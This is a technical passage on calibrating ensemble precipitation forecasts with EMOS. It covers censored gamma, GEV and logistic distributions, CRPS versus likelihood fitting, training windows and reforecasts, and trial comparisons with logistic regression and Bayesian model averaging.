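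The gamma family also matches how the skewness of rainfall changes. The distribution of observed rain is strongly skewed when the forecast amount is small and becomes less skewed as the amount rises. A gamma distribution has skewness 2/√k. Because the standard deviation of rain grows more slowly than its mean, k increases with the mean and the skewness falls.

#### Scheuerer and Hamill's three steps

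Scheuerer and Hamill developed their version of EMOS with twelve years of past forecasts from an 11-member American global ensemble, for 12-hour rainfall totals on a grid of about 1/8 of a degree.

The first step is to adjust the ensemble members by quantile mapping, which replaces each forecast with the observed amount of the same rank in the local climate. If the model exceeds 8 mm in 10% of periods and the observations exceed 12 mm just as often, a forecast of 8 mm becomes 12 mm. If the model predicts rain too often, the mapping also changes its lightest drizzle to zero. Because the highest quantiles are uncertain, the mapping is a straight line above the 90th percentile.

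The second step fits a censored, shifted gamma distribution to all the observations for the grid point and time of year, without using the forecasts. This climatological distribution has a mean μ_c, a standard deviation σ_c and a shift δ, and the forecast distribution uses the same shift.

The third step moves the climatological distribution according to the ensemble:

μ = (μ_c/α₁) × ln( 1 + (e^α₁ − 1) z )

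z = α₂ + α₃ × (fraction of wet members) + α₄ × (ensemble mean ÷ its average) + α₅ × (precipitable water ÷ its average)

σ = α₆σ_c (μ/μ_c)^α₇ + α₈ × MD.

Precipitable water is the total water vapour in the column of air above a place. It adds information in the warm season, when the model's rain forecasts depend heavily on how the model represents showers.

The logarithm makes the mean rise less than proportionally when forecasts are very high. When z = 1, the mean equals the climatological mean for any α₁. When z = 4, it is 3.7 times the climatological mean if α₁ = 0.05, but only 2.1 times if α₁ = 1. Scheuerer and Hamill included the logarithm because high ensemble forecasts are least reliable in summer and at long lead times.

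The spread σ has two terms. The first grows with the forecast mean, so wetter forecasts have wider distributions, and the second grows with the disagreement between members. If the ensemble has no skill, α₃, α₄, α₅ and α₈ should fall to zero and α₂ and α₆ should approach 1. The forecast then becomes the climatological distribution, just as MOS probabilities move towards the base rate when the model provides little information.

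#### Baran and Nemoda's direct version

Baran and Nemoda leave out the quantile mapping and the climatological fit. They connect the gamma distribution to the ensemble directly:

μ = a₀ + a₁f₁ + … + a_K f_K

σ² = b₀ + b₁ × (ensemble mean).

The shift δ is also a constant, independent of the ensemble, so the PoP changes from day to day only because μ and σ change. Interchangeable members share a coefficient. Szabó, Gascón and Baran (2022), in *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts*, applied the method to mixtures of two European ensembles, with grids of about 18 km and 29 km. Each group's mean had its own coefficient.

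Unusually, the variance depends on the ensemble mean rather than the ensemble spread. Baran and Nemoda chose this because uncertainty about rain grows with the expected amount, and because in their tests this equation did significantly better than one based on either the ensemble variance or the mean difference. Using the ensemble variance and the ensemble mean together did not improve the forecasts further.

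The equation also gives the change in skewness described above. If a₀ and b₀ are close to zero, the variance is proportional to the mean, so θ is constant and k grows with the mean. If the variance is three times the mean, a forecast mean of 1 mm gives k = 1/3 and a skewness of 3.5, and a mean of 9 mm gives k = 3 and a skewness of 1.2.

However, the method ignores some of the information in the ensemble. If all members are interchangeable, the forecast depends only on the ensemble mean. An ensemble of ten members with 1 mm each therefore gives the same PoP and the same chance of heavy rain as one with nine dry members and one member at 10 mm. Baran and Nemoda's tests suggest that this loss was small for their two small ensembles, but it could be larger for an ensemble with more members or a more informative spread. In Scheuerer and Hamill's larger data set, including the mean difference between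 members improved forecasts in the cool season but not in the warm season, even though their equation already linked σ to the forecast mean.

### The censored logistic distribution

The logistic distribution looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. Its distribution function is

Λ( (y − μ)/s ), where Λ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and censoring it at zero gives a PoP of Λ(μ/s). The chance of a value more than four standard deviations above the mean is about 0.07%, roughly 22 times the figure for a bell curve. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2017), in *Fine-Tuning Nonhomogeneous Regression for Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts*, use this family for ten stations in the Alps. In their equations, the ensemble mean sets the location μ and the ensemble standard deviation sets the scale s.

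The scale s must stay positive, so three forms of its equation are compared, for s, s² and log s. The equation for log s needs no restriction on its coefficients, because s = e^(log s) is always positive. The equations for s and s² need non-negative coefficients.

This family connects EMOS with logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no events. A separate logistic regression for each threshold q makes the log-odds of staying at or below q a linear function of the ensemble predictors. Extended logistic regression replaces the separate equations with one, in which the threshold itself is a predictor:

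P( Y ≤ q ) = Λ( α√q − η ),

where η is a linear function of predictors such as the ensemble mean. Dividing both terms by α shows what the equation implies:

P( √Y ≤ √q ) = Λ( (√q − η/α) / (1/α) ).

This is a logistic distribution for the square root of the rainfall, censored at zero, with location η/α and scale 1/α. If α = 2 and η = 1, for example, the location and scale are both 0.5. The chance of no rain is Λ(−1) = 26.9%, so the PoP is 73.1%, and the chance of more than 4 mm is 1 − Λ(2 × 2 − 1) = 4.7%.

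Messner and colleagues conclude that extended and censored logistic regression are essentially the same model and differ only in how they are estimated. Extended logistic regression uses only the category into which each observation fell, such as 1 to 5 mm, while censored regression uses the exact amount. The model's scale can also depend on the ensemble spread, as in EMOS.

The square root makes rainfall less skewed and its errors more even in size, so a symmetric curve fits better. Converted back to millimetres, the fitted curve also has a longer tail than a logistic curve fitted to the untransformed amounts. But such transformations distort the ensemble spread, as Scheuerer and Hamill illustrate with two five-member ensembles that both have a mean of 3 mm. The first forecasts 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 10 mm, and the second 0, 2.5, 3.5, 4 and 5 mm. The average difference between two members is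 4.0 mm in the first and 2.3 mm in the second. After a cube-root transformation, the differences are 0.60 and 0.73, so the ensemble with the 10 mm forecast appears the more certain of the two. A transformation does need fewer coefficients for the spread, which helps if the archive is short.

### Allowing for misplaced rain

A model may predict a band of showers correctly but put it 30 km too far east. The members at the gauge's location may then all be dry while heavy rain falls there. Small ensembles cannot represent every possible displacement, so Scheuerer also uses forecasts from the surrounding area. Grid points within a radius r receive weights proportional to

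1 − (distance/r)²,

which fall from a maximum at the gauge to zero at the edge of the circle. The weights then add up to 1.

Suppose r is 60 km and the circle contains only five grid points, one at the gauge and four 30 km away. Before rescaling, the point at the gauge has weight 1 and the others have weight 0.75 each, which adds up to 4. If a member forecasts 8 mm at one of the outer points and nothing elsewhere, its weighted average is 0.75 × 8/4 = 1.5 mm, and its weighted dry fraction is 81%. With only the grid point at the gauge, these would be 0 mm and 100%.

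These weighted values replace the member forecasts in the equation for m, and the scale gets a third term:

σ = β₀ + β₁ × (difference between members) + β₂ × (difference within the neighbourhood).

The second difference is the average absolute difference between grid points of the same member, weighted by distance. In the example, it is 2 × 0.1875 × 0.8125 × 8 = 2.4 mm. It would be close to zero for a member with steady rain over the whole circle and larger for one with scattered showers, even if both had the same average. In Scheuerer's fits for Germany, β₂ was higher than β₁ throughout the year, which suggests that misplaced rain is an important source of error.

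Averaging over a large circle blurs the effect of mountains, because it mixes wet slopes with dry valleys. Scheuerer therefore divides each forecast by a factor for how wet that grid point is in a typical year, takes the averages, and multiplies the results by the factor for the gauge's location. Scheuerer and Hamill use quantile mapping for the same purpose, adjusting each neighbouring forecast to the climate of the target point. They also merge the two kinds of spread into one MD, taken over all members and all grid points, so that there is one fewer coefficient to estimate.

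The best radius depends on how predictable the rain is. For Scheuerer's forecasts up to 18 hours ahead on a 2.8 km grid, it was about 60 km. For the coarser global ensemble, Scheuerer and Hamill found that radii of more than 300 km worked best at longer lead times and in summer.

### When every member is dry

The equations work least well when no member predicts rain, because the ensemble mean and spread are then both zero and only the constants remain. Scheuerer's starting values would give m = −1, σ = 0.1 and a chance of rain of about 1 in 40,000. Fitted constants would be less extreme, but they have to suit both days when every member is dry and days when a few members predict a little rain.

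In the direct gamma model, the result is a fixed distribution with mean a₀ and variance b₀. If a₀ = 0.5 mm, b₀ = 0.25 mm² and δ = 1 mm, the PoP is e^(−2) = 13.5% on every such day and at every place that shares the coefficients. That would be far too high in settled high-pressure weather, and might be too low on a summer afternoon with isolated thunderstorms that the weather model cannot resolve.

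Gebetsberger and colleagues found that unanimous forecasts are common. Among their 51-member forecasts of 24-hour totals for the second day, the most frequent outcomes were that all members were wet or that all were dry. When all were dry, the stations almost always stayed dry too. They therefore split the regression with an indicator z, which is 1 if every member is dry and 0 otherwise:

μ = β₀ + β₁ × (ensemble mean) × (1 − z) + β₂z

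log s = γ₀ + γ₁ × log(ensemble standard deviation) × (1 − z).

When all ensemble members are dry, the location is β₀ + β₂, and a strongly negative β₂ brings the PoP close to zero without affecting the forecasts for other days. Treating these days separately also avoids taking the logarithm of zero when the standard deviation is zero. Switching when half the members were dry worked about as well as requiring all 51 to be dry, but switching when only 2% were dry was clearly worse.

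The benefit of the split depends on the region and the lead time. It has less to correct at longer lead times, because unanimous forecasts become rarer. Where showers often follow a unanimously dry forecast, the same equations can produce a higher PoP for those days, but they don't distinguish between them. Neighbourhood predictors can separate some of these cases, such as a dry forecast with showers 20 km away and a dry forecast for the whole region.

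### One curve for dry days and downpours

The main objection to EMOS for rain is that the same parameters set the chance of a dry day and the chance of very heavy rain, although the processes behind the two may have little in common. In the GEV example, raising the shape from 0 to 0.2 increased the chance of more than 5 mm from 2.4 to 5.3%, but it also cut the PoP from 57.7 to 49.5%. Raising m from 0.60 to 0.94 mm would restore the PoP, but it would also increase the chance of more than 5 mm further, to 6.1%. The estimated parameters have to be a compromise across all days.

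Scheuerer's corrected forecasts appeared to deviate systematically from the diagonal of the reliability diagram at the 0.1 and 5 mm thresholds, which Scheuerer suggests may be due to the fixed distribution family. Scheuerer and Hamill found a related problem at very dry places. If the climatological shift is large compared with the mean, all positive rain comes from the far tail of the gamma curve, which then cannot change naturally into a forecast of likely rain. They limit the shift to the size of the mean and accept a slightly worse fit near zero.

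One alternative is to model the chance of rain and the amount separately. Scheuerer and Hamill agree that this is more flexible, but object that no single uncertainty parameter then affects both parts. Another is to mix two families of distributions. In *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, Baran and Lerch (2017) considered a weighted mixture of the censored GEV and gamma distributions, with all the parameters estimated together. The numerical optimisation worked poorly in initial tests, so they fitted the two models separately and combined their forecasts.

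The stronger argument for a parametric curve is that it helps with heavy rain, where data are scarce. In Scheuerer's data, 1,075 of 1,136 gauges recorded more than 15 mm in six hours on fewer than 1% of days in 2011. A method that estimates the chance of such a total only from past cases above 15 mm therefore has very little data. A parametric curve also uses the many days with light and moderate rain, and extends the pattern to heavier totals. This helps a lot if the distribution family is roughly right, but if its tail is wrong, the error is hard to detect because there are so few cases to check it against.

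Scheuerer and Hamill checked the fit of the gamma family as far as their archive allowed. For Atlanta, they pooled data from 201 grid points with a similar climate, which gave more than 200,000 forecast-observation pairs per season. They grouped the cases by ensemble mean and compared the observed deciles in each group with those from the fitted distributions. The two agreed fairly well for ensemble means up to 25 mm, though not everywhere, and the observed deciles became erratic at the highest amounts. This supports using the gamma family for ordinary and moderately heavy rain, but the comparison doesn't test the tail beyond the top decile, which matters for flood forecasts.

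The argument for a single curve is weaker for the PoP. Every past day provides data on whether it rained, so the archive is usually large enough to fit a separate equation for that one threshold. A service that publishes only a PoP could use ordinary logistic regression without assuming a distribution for the amounts. EMOS becomes more attractive when users want consistent probabilities at many thresholds, including some rarely reached in the archive.

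## Fitting EMOS: scores, training data and stability

Forecasters set the coefficients in the EMOS equations to the values that would have produced the best forecasts on past days. To do this, they need an archive of past forecasts with the amounts of rain that fell, and a score for a whole rainfall distribution.

### The CRPS by hand

The usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores at all thresholds. For a forecast distribution F and an observed amount y,

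CRPS(F, y) = ∫ ( F(t) − 1{y ≤ t} )² dt,

where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the observed amount is t or less and 0 otherwise. Like the Brier score, it is proper, and lower is better.

Suppose three members forecast 0, 1 and 5 mm and the gauge collects 3 mm. As the threshold rises, the share of members above it changes only at the forecast amounts, and the outcome changes only at 3 mm, so the integral is the sum of the areas of three rectangles.

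| Thresholds | Forecast chance of more | Did more fall? | Brier score | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 mm | 2/3 | yes | 1/9 | 1 mm | 0.111 mm |
| 1–3 mm | 1/3 | yes | 4/9 | 2 mm | 0.889 mm |
| 3–5 mm | 1/3 | no | 1/9 | 2 mm | 0.222 mm |

The CRPS is the total, 1.222 mm. It also has a second form,

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast distribution. The three members miss the observation by 3, 2 and 2 mm, or 2.333 mm on average. Two draws can land on nine ordered pairs of members, whose differences add up to 20 mm, an average of 2.222 mm. Subtracting half of that from 2.333 gives 1.222 mm again.

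Without the second term, the best forecast would always be the median alone, with no statement of uncertainty. For a one-member ensemble, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error in millimetres.

### What a closed form saves

Fitting requires many CRPS calculations. Thirty days of forecasts for the roughly 1,130 gauges in Scheuerer's German data supply almost 34,000 pairs of forecast and observation. An optimiser that chooses its direction by changing each of six coefficients in turn has to calculate the mean score at least seven times per step, or nearly 240,000 CRPS values. Approximating each integral numerically would multiply that work by the number of thresholds in the approximation. A closed form avoids this by replacing the integral with a few standard functions.

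The simplest case is the shifted exponential forecast from the previous section, with μ and σ both 3 mm and a shift δ of 1 mm, so that the scale θ is also 3 mm. If p is the PoP and q is the forecast chance of more than the observed amount y, the integral works out as

CRPS = y − 2θ(p − q) + θp²/2.

On a dry day, y is zero and q equals p, so the score is 3 × 0.513/2 = 0.77 mm. If 3 mm of rain falls, the score is 1.05 mm.

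Scheuerer and Hamill derived the formula for any censored, shifted gamma distribution. With Gₖ for the gamma distribution function of shape k and scale θ, and B for the beta function, it is

CRPS = (y + δ)(2Gₖ(y + δ) − 1) − δGₖ(δ)² + kθ(1 + 2Gₖ(δ)Gₖ₊₁(δ) − Gₖ(δ)² − 2Gₖ₊₁(y + δ)) − (kθ/π) B(½, k + ½)(1 − G₂ₖ(2δ)).

With k = 1 this reproduces the two exponential scores. Such a check is useful when programming these formulas, because the manuscripts online contain misprints. Baran and Nemoda's version of the gamma formula has δ where the scale θ belongs. Scheuerer's manuscript has 2/K² instead of 1/(2K²) in the CRPS of a K-member ensemble, which would give the three members a score of −2.1 mm, although the CRPS is an integral of squares and cannot be negative.

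Scheuerer's closed form for the censored GEV distribution is also numerically awkward when the shape ξ is close to zero, so Scheuerer calculates the score at a small negative and a small positive shape and interpolates. Baran and Lerch note that closed forms exist for all the single-family rain models they considered. Mixtures of families can be much slower to fit. *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) also tries maximum likelihood for one such model because of the computing time.

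### CRPS or maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is the traditional way to fit a statistical model, and it amounts to minimising the mean logarithmic score. For a censored rain distribution, the score on a dry day is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of no rain. On a wet day, it is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the observed amount.

Scheuerer preferred the CRPS partly because a few very bad forecasts affect it less, and even a good high-resolution model often puts a storm in the wrong place. The table shows this difference for the exponential forecast, giving both scores with μ and σ at 3 mm and again with both raised to 4 mm and the shift unchanged.

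| Observed amount | Logarithmic score, 3 mm | Logarithmic score, 4 mm | CRPS, 3 mm | CRPS, 4 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| 30 mm | 11.43 | 9.14 | 26.47 | 24.99 |
| 60 mm | 21.43 | 16.64 | 56.47 | 54.98 |

The change makes the forecast worse on a dry day and better on a very wet one. Under the logarithmic score, a single day with 30 mm outweighs nine dry days, and one with 60 mm outweighs nineteen. Under the CRPS, either outweighs only three. A few missed storms can therefore make forecasts from a likelihood fit too wet and too wide on ordinary days. But the heaviest falls have little influence on a CRPS fit, so some forecasters train with scores that give heavy rain more weight.

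Scheuerer's other reason was that the CRPS can handle a lump of probability at zero, but likelihood can too if the dry days have their own term. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), a paper on scoring software, finds that censored rain models that can be fitted by likelihood have a substantially better CRPS than the raw ensemble.

In direct comparisons for rain, fitting by CRPS has worked better than fitting by likelihood, though not by much where the size of the gap is reported. Baran and Nemoda found that their gamma model did worse on almost all the scores they checked when fitted by likelihood, but they did not publish the figures. Scheuerer and Hamill found CRPS fitting slightly better and reported that likelihood fitting tended to give distributions that were too wide.

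Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, offer an explanation. They fitted temperature forecasts for 11 stations in central Europe by maximum likelihood and by minimising the CRPS. When they assumed a bell curve at one Alpine station, maximum likelihood gave intervals that were too wide at some lead times, while minimising the CRPS gave sharper intervals but left too many observations in the extreme tails. When they switched to a distribution with an adjustable, heavier tail, the two methods agreed almost exactly. In simulations where they fitted the correct distribution family, both methods recovered the true coefficients, and the maximum likelihood estimates had slightly less scatter.

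A gap between the CRPS and likelihood fits is therefore a warning that the distribution family is wrong. By that reasoning, Baran and Nemoda's result suggests that the gamma distribution did not quite suit their data, but this is an extrapolation to rain, because Gebetsberger and colleagues studied only symmetric distributions. Likelihood fitting can also be numerically more stable than CRPS fitting, as *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2013) reports for a GEV model of wind speed.

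### Rolling windows

Many EMOS methods refit the coefficients every day on a rolling window of the most recent days. A shorter window adapts faster to seasonal changes, but a longer one gives more stable estimates. Three studies of rain used windows of quite different lengths.

| Data | Window | Gauges | Forecast-observation pairs | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 6-hour totals (Scheuerer) | 30 days | about 1,130 | about 34,000 | 6 |
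| US Northwest, 24-hour totals (Baran and Nemoda) | 70 days | 83 | about 3,900 | 12 |
| Hungary, 24-hour totals (Baran and Nemoda) | 55 days | 10 | 550 | 6 |

Scheuerer chose a 30-day training window to include enough wet days, without tuning the length to the data. Baran and Nemoda tried lengths from 20 to 100 days in steps of five. For the American ensemble, both the CRPS and the error of the median forecast were lowest at 70 days. For the Hungarian ensemble, both were lowest at 85 days, but they had almost levelled off by 55, so Baran and Nemoda used 55. They chose this length using data from 10 January to 25 March 2011, which is part of the period they then tested the model on, so the Hungarian scores may make the model look slightly better than it is.

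Neighbouring gauges tend to be wet or dry together, so a training window contains less information than you would expect from its number of pairs. Some of Scheuerer's coefficients swung unrealistically from week to week despite the 34,000 pairs.

The window also lags behind the season, and more so at long lead times. A model for six-day forecasts can be trained only on forecasts whose outcomes are already known, so a 30-day window covers forecasts issued from 35 to 6 days ago.

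### One station, a cluster or a whole region

A local model uses only past data from the station it serves. A regional model pools data from every station and gives them all the same coefficients, as in the three studies in the table. Kocsis and Baran (2026) write in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* that local models generally do better if the training period is long enough for a stable fit. Regional models need a much shorter training period but are poorly suited to large or varied areas.

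Clustering stations is a compromise between local and regional fitting. *Statistical post-processing of dual-resolution ensemble forecasts* (2018) describes an algorithm that groups stations with similar climates and similar recent forecast errors. Each group has its own regional model, and a station can change groups as its errors change.

Local models cannot forecast for a place without a gauge. Friedli, Ginsbourger and Bhend (2021) addressed this problem for Switzerland in *Area-covering postprocessing of ensemble precipitation forecasts using topographical and seasonal conditions*. In their first tests, with 140 stations, local models beat the regional one. The researchers then fitted a model for each target location using only the stations most similar to it in elevation, which they took from a coarse 31 km grid to leave out individual peaks and valleys. At 327 further stations, these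 models performed as well as local models without being fitted to those stations' own records.

Post-processing can also make forecasts worse. In the Swiss tests, even the local models scored worse than the raw ensemble between June and September 2017. Friedli and colleagues therefore added a preliminary check. They hold back the most comparable earlier months, such as the same month a year before, and test whether the correction would have helped. If not, they issue the raw ensemble. The check reduced the CRPS by up to a further 1.7% but made calibration slightly poorer.

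### Reforecasts and why rain needs long records

Weather services change their models often, so an archive of forecasts from the current version is usually short. A service can extend the archive with reforecasts. It runs the current model from the observed conditions of dates years or decades ago and stores the results with the weather that followed.

Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008), in *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part II*, corrected rain forecasts for autumn 2005 with logistic regression, training it either on reforecasts or on the latest 30 days. The European Centre had made the reforecasts by rerunning its 2005 model once a week for every autumn from 1982 to 2001. For more than 1 mm in 12 hours, the two training sets gave almost equally skilful forecasts. For more than 10 mm, a two-day forecast trained on reforecasts was as skilful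 as a half-day forecast trained on 30 days. For short-range temperature forecasts, 30 days of training data had been nearly enough.

This difference arises because every day provides a useful temperature error, but a dry day provides little information about how well the model forecasts heavy rain. If more than 10 mm falls in 2% of periods, 30 periods at one place contain 0.6 such cases on average, while the 280 reforecast dates contain about six.

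Six is still a small number, so Hamill and colleagues also used data from ten other grid points. These had to have a similar rainfall climate, lie within about 800 km, and be far enough apart for their errors to be largely independent. Without the extra data, one map of the probability of more than 10 mm of rain had a patch of near-zero values in western Nebraska that the smooth ensemble forecast did not justify.

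Reforecasts take a lot of computing, but they need not be daily. For the older American model, 25 years of daily reforecasts gave hardly more skill than 20 years of weekly ones supplemented with data from other grid points. Scheuerer and Hamill had daily reforecasts and fitted each grid point and month separately, using a 91-day season from each of 11 years, about 1,000 days in total. This was too little data for very dry places, so where rain fell in fewer than 5% of periods, they added data from neighbouring grid points.

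### Standardising by local climate

Another way to pool data is to remove the differences between places before fitting. Stauffer, Umlauf and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble postprocessing of daily precipitation sums over complex terrain*, convert each observation and forecast into a standardised anomaly,

anomaly = (amount − local long-term mean) ÷ local long-term standard deviation.

Suppose rainfall has a mean of 3 mm and a standard deviation of 6 mm in a valley, and 9 mm and 12 mm on a mountain. Then 15 mm in the valley and 33 mm on the mountain are both anomalies of 2. The forecasts are converted in the same way, but with the model's own climate at each place, which removes much of the local bias.

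One regression can then serve all stations. To forecast for any point, with or without a gauge, the forecaster multiplies the predicted anomaly by the local standard deviation and adds the local mean. The method still needs good climate maps, which are hard to draw in mountains with few gauges. The censoring point also has to differ from place to place, because a dry day is an anomaly of −0.5 in the valley and −0.75 on the mountain.

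### Overfitting and its remedies

A fit is overfitted when it matches chance features of its training days. It scores well on those days but worse on new ones. The risk of overfitting rises with the number of coefficients and falls with the number of independent training days.

The simplest remedy is to give interchangeable members equal weights. Suppose two members have independent errors of the same typical size. Over a short training window, one will look better by luck, and the fit might give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The error variance of the weighted average is then 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 times that of a single member, which is 16% higher than the 0.5 from equal weights. Baran and Nemoda gave the ten perturbed members of the Hungarian ensemble one shared weight and the unperturbed run its own. Kocsis and Baran needed only four coefficients for 50 members.

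Scheuerer's remedy was to stop the optimiser early, because the first steps make the big adjustments and later ones mostly fit noise. Coefficients should change little from one day to the next, so each day's fit starts from the previous day's values and takes one step of BFGS, a standard optimisation method, instead of continuing until the score stops improving. Only the first day gets ten steps, because its starting values are guesses.

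This leaves the CRPS on the training days higher than it could be, but the forecasts for new days were slightly better and the coefficients changed smoothly with the seasons. The weight on the fraction of dry members stabilized the most. It affects the CRPS so little that it varied widely under the full fit, whereas the weight on the ensemble mean was steady either way. For their gamma version, however, Baran and Nemoda got better results by starting from the same fixed values every day.

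### When the weather model changes

The coefficients describe the errors of one version of a weather model. Suppose the old version forecasts 25% too much rain, and the fit multiplies the ensemble mean by 0.8. If an upgrade removes the bias, the same coefficient makes the corrected forecasts 20% too low from the first day.

A rolling training window adjusts to a model upgrade by itself, but slowly. With a 30-day window, the training data for six-day forecasts include nothing from the new version for almost a week, and the last old forecast drops out after about five weeks. In between, EMOS is fitted to a mix of both versions. A long archive without reforecasts is a bigger problem, because most of its forecasts come from model versions no longer in use.

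The service can use reforecasts of past dates from the new version to refit the coefficients before the switch. Stauffer and colleagues' method uses only the four most recent reforecasts, so it adapts to each upgrade automatically.

Reforecasts may differ from live forecasts in other ways. The reforecasts Hamill and colleagues used started from a reconstruction of past weather made with an older technique than the one used for the live forecasts. They also had 15 members, while the European Centre's ensemble now has 51. The mean difference MD in Scheuerer's equations depends on ensemble size because it counts each member's zero difference from itself. It averages 93% of the true value with 15 members and 98% with 51, so a coefficient learned from the smaller ensemble makes forecasts from the larger one slightly too wide. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that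 minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) derives a similar dependence on size for methods that rescale the members to minimise the CRPS.

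## How EMOS compares with raw ensembles and earlier statistical methods

EMOS is useful only if it forecasts new days better than the alternatives. The simplest alternative is to publish the raw ensemble counts. Forecasters also had two good statistical methods for rain, logistic regression and Bayesian model averaging, before Scheuerer adapted EMOS to it. Most direct comparisons used ensembles that ran between 2007 and 2014. Weather services have upgraded their models since then, so the size of the gains may be different for current ensembles.

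### Logistic regression

Early MOS fitted a straight line to past outcomes coded 1 or 0. Logistic regression fits the line to the logarithm of the odds instead, so the probability always stays between 0 and 1:

log( p/(1 − p) ) = a + b × (ensemble mean)^r.

The power r is usually a root. For example, if the fit gives a = −2 and b = 2 with a fourth root (r = 1/4), the chance of rain is 12% when the ensemble mean is zero, 50% when it is 1 mm and 88% when it is 16 mm. With the fourth root, an increase from 0 to 1 mm changes the predictor as much as an increase from 1 to 16 mm, which suits forecasts of whether any rain will fall. In Scheuerer's tests on German data, the fourth root gave much better forecasts than the original version of the predictor.

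Extended logistic regression, which uses the threshold as a predictor, amounts to a censored logistic distribution for the root of the rainfall, so Scheuerer regards it as essentially an EMOS method. To fit it, however, the analyst turns each observation into a yes-or-no outcome at each of a few chosen thresholds and gives every threshold equal weight.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) gives every ensemble member a distribution of its own and then takes their weighted average:

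forecast distribution = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_K g_K.

Here g_k is the distribution of rainfall given the forecast of member k, and the weights w_k add up to 1. In the version for rain that Vogel and colleagues describe, each g_k has two parts. A logistic regression on the cube root of the member's forecast, with an extra term for a forecast of exactly zero, gives the chance of a dry day. On wet days, the cube root of the rainfall follows a gamma distribution. The weights reflect how well each member performed in the training period, and interchangeable members have equal weights.

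Suppose three ensemble members forecast 0, 1 and 8 mm of rain and have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If past data give a 20, 60 and 90% chance of rain after such forecasts, the combined probability of rain is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 46%. If the chances of more than 5 mm are 1, 5 and 50%, the combined probability of more than 5 mm is 12%.

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) averages a separate distribution for each ensemble member, so its forecast can take shapes that a single EMOS curve cannot. If half the members are dry and half forecast 20 mm, BMA can put one peak near zero and another near 20 mm. It also has separate coefficients for the chance of a dry day, so the fit can correct that chance without changing the heavy-rain tail.

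This flexibility requires more coefficients. If eight members each have their own weight, logistic regression and gamma mean, and share only the equation for the variance, the model has 49 free coefficients, compared with 12 in the gamma EMOS model for the same ensemble. Thomas Hamill, an early critic of the method, pointed out that the usual fitting algorithm could give members very unequal weights, and attributed this to overfitting.

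BMA also adds spread, because the variance of the mixture is the variance between the members' distributions plus the average variance within them. This helps when an ensemble is too narrow, but it can make an ensemble that already has enough spread too wide.

### Three trials against the raw ensemble

Scheuerer compared all three methods on a German ensemble of 20 members with a 2.8 km grid. The forecasts, from runs started at midnight, were for rain between 12:00 and 18:00 UTC on each day of 2011 at about 1,130 gauges. Every method used the preceding 30 days for training.

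Baran and Nemoda compared BMA with two forms of EMOS, one using a censored GEV distribution and the other their own censored gamma. One trial used an eight-member ensemble over the north-western United States in 2008, with 20,522 forecast-observation pairs. The other used an eleven-member Hungarian ensemble for ten cities between late November 2010 and late March 2011, with 1,180 pairs, of which 394 were wet. Both trials used 24-hour totals from runs started about two days before the end of the 24 hours.

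The table gives the improvement over the raw ensemble, measured by the Brier score for single thresholds and by the CRPS for the whole distribution. A minus sign means the corrected forecast was worse.

| Trial | Score | Extended logistic regression | BMA | GEV EMOS | Gamma EMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Any rain | 7.9% | 4.2% | 5.5% | – |
| | More than 5 mm | 4.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% | – |
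| | More than 10 mm | 4.8% | 2.2% | 5.7% | – |
| | More than 15 mm | 4.4% | 3.1% | 4.0% | – |
| | CRPS | 5.2% | 2.4% | 5.4% | – |
| US Northwest | Any rain | – | 41.9% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| | More than 5 mm | – | 23.1% | 21.9% | 24.3% |
| | More than 30 mm | – | 18.8% | 23.5% | 23.7% |
| | CRPS | – | 19.6% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Hungary | Any rain | – | 15.1% | 16.6% | 9.4% |
| | More than 5 mm | – | −26.5% | −2.2% | −1.1% |
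| | More than 7 mm | – | −13.6% | −3.0% | −2.5% |
| | More than 9 mm | – | −2.3% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| | CRPS | – | −9.8% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

The north-western ensemble needed the most correction because it was too narrow and often too wet. Gamma EMOS lowered its CRPS from 2.929 to 2.252 mm. The central interval then covered 80.5% of observations instead of 68.0%, against a nominal 77.8%, even though it was slightly narrower on average (8.35 mm instead of 8.60). A narrower interval can cover more observations if the correction also shifts it towards where they fall. BMA lowered the CRPS to 2.357 mm, about 85% of the improvement from EMOS, so the choice of method mattered much less than correcting the ensemble at all.

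The German ensemble was only slightly too narrow and moderately too wet, and the gains were about 5%. Scheuerer tested the daily differences in CRPS and found EMOS significantly better than the raw ensemble and BMA (p < 0.01 for both), but not significantly different from extended logistic regression (p = 0.63). Logistic regression was more reliable and EMOS had better resolution. Scheuerer thinks this is plausible because EMOS uses the untransformed ensemble mean and so stays closer to the raw forecasts. BMA gave too little probability to medium and high amounts.

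Adding forecasts from the surrounding 60 km raised the CRPS gain of EMOS from 5.4% to about 7.2%, and adjusting for local climate raised it further to about 7.6%. The total increase of about 2.2 percentage points is far larger than the gap between EMOS and extended logistic regression (0.2) but smaller than the gap between EMOS and BMA (3.0). The other methods did not use the neighbourhood data, so the increase doesn't show that EMOS is the better method. The 60 km radius was also chosen using the same year of data as the scores, although radii from 50 to 80 km did nearly as well.

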